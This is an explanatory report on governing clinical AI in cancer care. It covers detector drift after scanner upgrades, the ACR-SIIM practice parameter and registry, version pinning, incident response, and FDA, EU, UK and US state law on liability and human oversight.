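A clear case of drift comes from Aberdeen, where the screening service upgraded the software on four mammography machines at different times. Researchers later ran a detector on the stored images. It would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The detector had not changed, and the rate for each machine jumped when that machine was upgraded. The researchers fixed the problem by setting a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

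The human readers' recall rate hardly changed, so a chart of their decisions would have looked normal. A hospital therefore needs a separate chart of the share of women the detector flags. It also needs a rule that anyone planning to upgrade a scanner must first tell the people responsible for the AI.

The London shadow run shows how hard it can be to identify a single cause. Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines, a different mix of patients and more selective human readers as reasons the old threshold no longer worked. They wanted the detector to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader. After they raised the threshold, the detector just met this limit at one service but exceeded it by more than three points at the other. Weekly results varied so much that further drift would have been hard to spot.

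### The American practice parameter and registry

In May 2026, the American College of Radiology announced that its council had approved a practice parameter for AI in medical imaging, a guide to choosing, testing and monitoring such software. SIIM (2026), the imaging informatics society that helped write it, calls it the first comprehensive "operating manual" for the field. According to the college's announcement, each practice should:

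- set up a governance group with clinical, technical and compliance leaders
- keep an inventory of every AI tool, with its version and intended use
- test each tool locally before deployment
- monitor it for drift and safety problems, and define "stop rules"
- protect patients' data and log access to it

A preview text of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that the person who proposes a new tool should not sit on the group that decides on it. The inventory should include local test results, staff training records and monitoring data. Practices may also track how often doctors override the AI, which can reveal a doctor who needs training or a tool that works badly.

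The preview has no stop rules or criteria for returning to an earlier version, so a hospital has to write its own. Suppose a detector normally flags 6% of women. Among the first 500 women after an update, the hospital would expect 30 flags, with a standard deviation of about 5. It could decide in advance to return to the earlier version if the new one flags 46 or more, or 14 or fewer. For an agent that prepares drug orders, one dangerous dose that passes the automatic checks could be enough reason to return to the earlier version.

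The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares a hospital's AI results with those of other hospitals. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* list four kinds of data that hospitals send:

- details of the examination, such as the equipment and protocol
- the AI's result
- the patient's demographic details
- the text of the radiologist's report, without identifying details

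A language model reads the radiologist's report and extracts the finding, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the brain. The registry compares that finding with the imaging AI's result and shows the hospital how often the two agree over time. Staff can then look up the cases where they disagree.

This is a cheap way to monitor thousands of cases, but it uses the radiologist's report as the reference standard. If the radiologist and the detector both miss a tumour, the registry counts the case as agreement. The language model can also misread a report, which is why the college calls its answers "surrogate ground truth". The 12 uses listed in the college's announcement include detecting bleeding in the brain, detecting collapsed lungs and assessing breast density, but not detecting cancer.

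In June 2026, 26 health systems with 171 facilities were taking part, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. The American College of Radiology is working on links to electronic health records to get better reference standards. For cancer, these links could in principle add biopsy results and later diagnoses. In July, the college said it was also preparing to monitor models that draft whole reports.

### An update can lose cancers

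*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer version of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version performed better overall. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, it raised 58 to the top score of 10 but lowered 11 that the older version had scored 10. Both radiologists had considered three of those 11 at least moderately suspicious. Among the interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it.

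Suppose a service gives a second reading only to scans with a score of 10, as in MASAI. If it installed the newer version, those 11 women would no longer get a second reading, and the service would have to double-read 642 more examinations, an increase of about 5%. A hospital should therefore run both versions on the same stored cases and compare the averages, but also examine the cancers that the new version scores lower.

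In the United States, manufacturers normally need a new authorisation for a significant change to a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. If a change stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

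A plan for a mammogram detector might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set does not fall. It would not cover a switch from marking scans for a radiologist to clearing them without a radiologist reading them, because that is a new use. The limit on changes to UpDoc's dosing logic is the same kind of limit.

The hospital still has to test each update on its own machines, and should be able to postpone it until the tests are finished.

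### When the model underneath changes

Many agents send their questions to a language model that another company runs. That company may replace the model to save money or improve its answers to general questions, without considering how this affects cancer care. Doctors may not notice, because the agent's name and interface stay the same. A change control plan binds the manufacturer that submitted it but doesn't give the manufacturer control over the model's supplier.

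Version pinning reduces this problem. Suppliers often offer a general model name, which always points to the latest version, and dated versions that stay the same. The manufacturer should use a dated version and record it with every answer. It also has to track changes to the search program, the guidelines, the connected tools and its own instructions to the model, because any of these changes can alter a recommendation. The hospital's inventory should list the model version and all these other components.

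Pinning the model version does not guarantee identical behaviour, because the supplier may still change safety filters or other software around the model. A hospital can run a few fixed test cases every day to catch sudden changes. It should run each case several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

The hospital needs a larger retest before the manufacturer switches to a new version. Suppose specialists judge the old version's recommendations acceptable in 360 of 400 past tumour board cases and the new version's in 368. The new version may have corrected eight errors and made no new ones, or corrected 28 and made 20 new ones. If it made 20 new errors, the specialists need to read them, and the hospital should reject the update if several involve the wrong dose, even though the total improved.

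The contract should require enough notice of a new version for the hospital to retest it. If the tests take eight weeks and correcting any faults takes another four, 30 days' notice would force the hospital to choose between an untested model and no model. The practice parameter's preview text calls for manufacturers to supply release notes and warn customers before deploying a new version, but doesn't specify a notice period.

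Staying with an old version also has disadvantages. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and suppliers eventually retire old ones. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers can keep it for longer, but then has to maintain and secure it.

### What to do after an incident

Suppose a detector acts as the second reader, and an update mistakenly raises its threshold. The hospital discovers this after six weeks, when 3,000 women have been screened. It could proceed as follows:

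1. Stop the affected function. The radiologist on duty should be able to do this at any hour without calling a meeting. Other functions can continue if they don't depend on the fault. Going back to the earlier version helps only if the update caused the problem. After a scanner upgrade, the earlier version might fail in the same way.
2. Keep the records. The hospital needs the images, scores, thresholds, software versions and doctors' decisions. For an agent, it also needs the documents retrieved, the tool calls and the draft that the doctor saw. Automatic deletion can destroy this evidence. In the study by Luis and colleagues, the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and one trust's data were extracted too late for parts of the analysis.
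3. Find the affected patients. If the stored scores are correct, the hospital can list the women whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. Suppose there are 240, of whom the service has already recalled 15. Radiologists should reread the other 225 first. If the scores themselves are wrong, the service may have to reread the scans of everyone it cleared.
4. Report the fault. The manufacturer should hear the same day, because other hospitals may have it too. The hospital also reports to the regulator where required, and tells patients whose care may have suffered.
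5. Review what happened. Someone who did not install the system should lead the review and find out why the checks missed the fault. The hospital then tests the correction on stored cases and in a shadow run, and the governance group decides whether to restart the system.

Hospitals can't rely on staff reports alone to discover incidents. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low. A radiologist who sees one missed cancer may also be unable to tell that it is part of a pattern.

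### Running the service without AI

The hospital has to know beforehand who will do the software's work when it is off. A service that had reduced its staff to match the 44% cut in readings in the MASAI trial would need about 80% more readings than usual to return to double reading. It could get help from a neighbouring service, or put urgent cases first and let some routine results wait. It should not send out normal results after a single reading to avoid a delay, unless it has evidence that one reader is safe without the software.

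Other tasks also take longer without AI. A program at the Mayo Clinic outlines arteries in the head and neck for three-dimensional models. Cook and colleagues found that the median turnaround time was 19 minutes when the program worked and 44 minutes when specialists had to start from scratch. Without an agent that proposes chemotherapy, an oncologist would go back to searching the record and a pharmacist would check the dose calculation by hand.

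An occasional planned shutdown would test the arrangements for working without the AI and give staff practice in case regular use has weakened their skills. If the service cannot run safely for a day without the software, it needs more staff or a tested substitute before it depends on the software any further.

A hospital may need to withdraw a system permanently if the cause of an incident remains unknown, the supplier no longer supports a version that passed the tests, or monitoring takes more time than the software saves. It should then disconnect the software from the patient record and remove it from the doctors' screens, but keep the logs. In breast screening, women whose mammograms the system helped to clear may develop interval cancers up to three years later, and investigators will need to know which version read their scans.

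## What the law requires and who answers for a mistake

American, European and British law all treat a program that analyzes mammograms as a medical device, so it must meet safety rules before a hospital can buy it. In the United States, a program that analyzes only the written record can be exempt from those rules if a doctor can check the reasons for its advice. The doctor's review also matters when a court decides who pays for a mistake.

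### When American software is not a device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The agency's current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains four conditions, and a program must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace or a genetic sequence.
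2. It works with medical information, such as written reports, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, without relying primarily on them.

The first condition covers tissue slides as well as scans, so cancer detectors are devices even if they only mark a suspicious spot for a radiologist. But a radiologist's written report counts as medical information. A program can therefore use the words "BI-RADS category 4 lesion" without being a device, while a program that finds the lesion is one. The FDA gives several examples from cancer care:

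| What the software does | FDA position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer that a pathologist has confirmed | Not a device, if doctors can review the basis | It uses a written diagnosis |
| Suggests extra ultrasound because of family history, earlier mammogram results and a BRCA1 gene test | Not a device, if doctors can review the basis | It uses written results |
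| Summarises a radiologist's findings and adds one diagnosis based on guidelines | The FDA does not enforce the device rules | Only one recommendation is clinically appropriate |
| Does the same, but also measures the tumour on the image | Device | It analyses an image |
| Recommends drugs from a file of the patient's genetic variants | Device | Genetic sequences are patterns |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing which facts it used | Device | Doctors cannot review the basis |

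One agent can contain both exempt and regulated software. Ferber's agent looks up drugs for a known mutation, which might be exempt, but it also measures tumours on scans and looks for mutations on slides, which would not be. A system like OMGs, which bases its advice on clinical reports, could be entirely exempt from device regulation.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The four conditions are in the statute, and the FDA changed only how it applies them. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a program that gave a single recommendation or a risk score failed the third condition. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The program is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse this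 policy without a new law.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA left "clinically appropriate" undefined, so developers have to judge when only one option is appropriate. This judgment is easy for some infections, but cancer specialists often disagree about treatment. A developer whose program always names one drug also has a commercial reason to conclude that no other is appropriate.

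The FDA also changed how it treats urgency, which now counts only under the fourth condition. A doctor who has to act at once has no time to review the basis of the advice and is more prone to automation bias. The FDA is therefore lenient towards a score that predicts the risk of future heart disease, but not towards one that predicts risk over the next 24 hours. At a public briefing in March titled *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA staff said that some 24-hour predictions could still qualify. Most decisions about cancer treatment can wait a few days, so an agent for tumour boards would pass this test more easily than one for an emergency department. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis in a patient on chemotherapy would remain a device.

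### Why it matters that a doctor can check the advice

When software shows its reasons, the doctor can look up the source and disagree. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by naming the facts the program used, describing how they tested it and pointing out missing information. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs should also provide the full study reports and identify the studies that best match the patient. At the March briefing, FDA staff confirmed that a language model can qualify if it allows this kind of review.

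The condition's weakness is that it concerns what a doctor could check, and doctors often don't check. An oncologist could find the faulty citations in a plan from Ferber's agent by opening the sources, but a busy one might see a list of respected guidelines and not open them. A developer could test for this by giving oncologists plans with planted errors and counting how many they catch. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests, but it doesn't recommend a particular method.

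### The case for lighter rules and the objection

The law firm Frier Levitt argues that the old rule forced developers to offer artificial choices where guidelines point to one option. A program that could identify the right antibiotic had to list alternatives to avoid being regulated as a medical device. Listing alternatives was not clearly safer, because radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer's team followed wrong advice most often when it came at the top of a ranked list.

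Supporters also argue that delay harms patients. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that more than 40 million rural Americans live in areas with too few primary care providers. A small clinic with no oncologist might get specialist-level support from software that would otherwise spend years in review or never be built.

Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, warn that many tools for suggesting diagnoses or taking medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. They worry most about agents that work alone and call a doctor only when they recognise a difficult case. They compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office. They argue that AI is poor at recognising its own limits and that companies may have little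 incentive to improve this without pressure from regulators. They also think that explaining a recommendation is not enough, because an explanation can omit the important detail or bury it in too much information.

In *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements*, Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, sees a problem with the FDA's examples of exempt or tolerated software because they include programs that recommend antibiotics or intravenous fluids, which hospital patients can need urgently.

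The exemption is easy to defend for a program that looks up one guideline, because a doctor can check the answer in a minute. It is much harder to defend for an agent that has searched hundreds of documents, because the oncologist can read what the agent cites but has no practical way to review what it overlooked. The four conditions do not clearly distinguish these cases.

Other safeguards are weak too. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), much of the AI now entering hospitals, including models that hospitals build themselves, is outside the FDA's authority. The article criticises the removal of a separate federal rule that required developers to publish how they would validate and update their software. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes how ambiguous rules and light enforcement let hospitals carry on as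 before, even where the FDA has authority.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

European law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent, government-authorised organisation that assesses devices. The AI Act, a general law on AI, classes AI devices that need this certificate as high-risk and adds further duties.

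Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help users stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial followed wrong advice.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time, but a hospital that allows only two minutes for a complex plan is not giving enough support. Hospitals must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and keep its logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months would be too short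 for a mammogram detector, because an interval cancer may appear years later.

Neither article binds the makers or users of medical devices yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and AI systems under device law now have until 2 August 2028 to meet the high-risk duties, as Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) reports. This is the position in early December 2026:

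| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Applies, with extra time for some older devices |
| Support for staff to learn about AI (Article 4) | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system (Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

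The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened Article 4. Hospitals and manufacturers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge. The regulation cites the burden on smaller organisations as the reason for the change.

Manufacturers complain about having to satisfy both the AI law and the medical device law. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both. Some of the duplication is only formal, because one integrated assessment covers both laws, according to *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies.

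The amended Act also allows the European Commission to limit some AI duties where device law protects patients at least as well. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* lists Article 14 among the duties the Commission may limit, but not Article 26. The Commission could therefore reduce a manufacturer's duty to make oversight possible without changing the hospital's duty to provide it. The Commission must adopt these measures by 2 August 2027.

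A more far-reaching proposal would move medical devices to another part of the Act, where the high-risk duties apply only if the Commission activates them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements but asked for rules on documentation and human oversight in health institutions, Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU. Hospitals preparing for August 2028 cannot yet be sure which duties they will have.

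### The British position

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI as a medical device under regulations from 2002. Those regulations place much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers assess their own products. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. In England, manufacturers and hospitals must also meet NHS safety standards.

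In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules, including how to divide legal liability. Its call for evidence received 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the figure does not represent public opinion.

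The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It wants regulation to follow a product throughout its life, because AI products change and may perform differently from one hospital to another (HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). It also proposes an "L-plate" for new systems, named after the sign on learner drivers' cars, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* describes as authorisation in stages. For instance, a detector might start at a few hospitals with two human readers and be used more widely as evidence builds up. The commission also suggests continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA (MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026).

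These recommendations are not law. The government published them in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) and at the same time promised a separate response on how to take them forward.

### State laws on review and telling patients

American states regulate doctors and insurers, so they can require a human decision even when the FDA does not regulate the software. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell their patients that they use it. An Illinois law from August 2025 forbids therapists to use AI-generated treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved.

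California's Senate Bill 1120 prohibits insurers from using software alone to deny a cancer drug as not medically necessary. Only a physician or another qualified professional may make that decision.

Another California law, Assembly Bill 3030, covers messages about a patient's health written by generative AI. The clinic must add a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a person. It doesn't need the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A patient may therefore never learn that AI wrote a letter if the doctor approved it after a quick glance.

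States can also loosen restrictions on software. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions by itself.

The EU's AI Act requires that patients be told when they are chatting with an AI agent, unless this is obvious, but it does not require that they be told when an AI detector has read their mammogram. Its duty to inform people about high-risk systems applies to a separate list of uses, such as recruitment, and not to AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. Data protection law may still require that patients be given some information. The British commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, told Healthcare Management that patients want to know when AI is used.

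Telling patients that AI is used in their care lets them ask questions or, where possible, decline it. But a notice does little to prevent errors, because patients cannot judge whether the radiologist looked carefully.

### Who might pay for one missed tumour

Suppose a detector marks a small tumour on a woman's mammogram. The radiologist takes it for normal tissue, and the woman receives a normal result. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and by then the cancer has spread to her lymph nodes.

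To win a negligence claim against the radiologist, the patient generally has to show that he fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this harmed her. Showing that he missed a tumour or dismissed the software's mark is not enough, because careful radiologists also miss some tumours and most marks are false alarms. Her lawyers would ask whether a competent radiologist who looked at the same spot would have recalled her for more tests.

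She then has to show that the delay harmed her. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost the case because even with a prompt diagnosis he would probably not have survived that long. Some American states allow claims for a lost chance. In England, our patient would do better to claim for harm that the delay probably caused, such as chemotherapy she would not otherwise have needed.

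The hospital usually answers for the negligence of doctors it employs. In England, a claim over NHS hospital care is normally made against the NHS trust rather than the doctor. A hospital can also be at fault itself, for example if it never tested the detector on its new scanner or gave the radiologist too many scans to read. A patient needs the test results, staffing records and software logs for such a claim, and may struggle to bring it if the hospital has not kept them.

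The manufacturer is the hardest target if the detector worked, as it did here. The outlook changes with the cause of the error:

| What went wrong | Likely main target | What the patient would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist dismissed a correct mark | Doctor or employer | A competent reader would have recalled her |
| The detector and radiologist both missed a visible tumour | Doctor or employer | The same, plus a defect if she also sues the manufacturer |
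| The hospital used an untested threshold after a scanner upgrade | Hospital | Reasonable checks would have found the problem |
| A faulty update stopped the detector from marking tumours | Manufacturer | The update was defective and caused the delay |
| Software cleared the scan and nobody read it | Hospital or manufacturer | The arrangement was unsafe or the software defective |

More than one party may be liable for a mistake. A single missed tumour does not prove that a detector is defective, since every detector misses some.

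In the United States, most detectors reach the market through FDA clearance, which involves comparing the detector with an existing device. Since the Supreme Court decided *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996, clearance has generally not protected manufacturers from claims under state law. Manufacturers can still argue that they adequately warned the doctor and that the doctor, not the company, had the duty to pass on the warning or act on it.

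### The new European product liability rules

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly includes software and AI. A patient harmed by a defective detector does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

She still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence lies inside a neural network. Under the directive, if she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm. In both cases the manufacturer can still try to prove that there was no defect. If the technology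 makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or its link to the harm is likely.

The manufacturer remains responsible for updates it controls and for failing to supply updates the product needs to stay safe. A mistake by the radiologist does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. A hospital that substantially modifies the software can become liable as a manufacturer.

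The new rules do not apply to products already on the market. If our patient's hospital bought its detector in 2024, she would normally have to rely on the old ones, although a substantial later modification might bring the detector under the new directive. National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

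### How mock jurors judge a dismissed mark

Radiologists have some reason to fear a log showing that the software flagged what they missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, a chest abnormality in a patient who later died. Some participants were told nothing about AI, while others were told that AI had found the abnormality or that it had also missed it. Some of this second group were also told how often the AI was wrong.

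Study participants were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* They were less likely to do so when they knew the AI's error rates. That makes sense for screening, because a juror who knows that most flags are false alarms can see why a radiologist would dismiss one.

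Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that in a later experiment by the same team, nearly 300 mock jurors heard about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, he read the scan once, after the AI had. In the other, he read it first without the AI and again with its result. Jurors sided with the patient less often when he had read it twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off because two readings take longer.

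Having a doctor read a scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterward looks better to jurors, but it may not be much safer for patients. In Pesapane's experiment with mammograms, reading first gave little protection. A hospital that adopts two readings to protect itself in court should therefore also measure whether they catch more errors.

These experiments show how people react to a short description, but a real jury hears expert witnesses, and many cases settle before trial. They are also weak evidence about England, where a judge decides negligence claims against doctors. Still, the fear of being sued could change how radiologists work. The detector in Aberdeen would have recalled more than three times as many women as routine reading did. If that fear stopped radiologists from dismissing marks, many healthy women would have unnecessary tests. A short note on why a mark looked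 harmless would give the radiologist some protection without adding to those tests.

### Does a signature make anyone responsible?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

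An oncologist who has to approve 60 AI-written treatment plans in two hours has two minutes for each. Checking the citations alone could take 13 minutes a plan, or 13 hours in all. If she approves all 60 and one leaves out a recent kidney result, the log will show her name, the time and her approval, and it will look as though she had a chance to stop the error.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, makes a broader criticism in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 policies. He argues that people mostly cannot supervise algorithms as these policies expect, and that requiring them to do so makes faulty systems look acceptable. He wants organisations to show that human oversight works before relying on it. In KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a physician raises a similar worry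 about the January guidance, arguing that it puts liability back on doctors even though the software's influence on them is hard to regulate.

Defenders of requiring a doctor's signature reply that a patient needs a person who can explain the decision, correct it and answer for it. Regulators can strike a doctor off the medical register, but not a language model. Without a named doctor, the manufacturer can blame the hospital's settings, the hospital can blame the software, and the patient may get no explanation from either. A doctor whose name is on the plan also has a strong reason to refuse unsafe working conditions. Hughes says patients themselves ask for clear accountability.

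This is a good argument for naming someone, but it doesn't justify always naming the last person to handle the case. It is fair to hold the oncologist responsible for approving a drug when the record in front of her showed failing kidneys, but not for the two-minute limit unless she set it. The manager who set the limit should have to sign for that decision and provide evidence that doctors working at that pace catch planted errors. If the doctors miss most of the errors, the hospital should give them more time or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.
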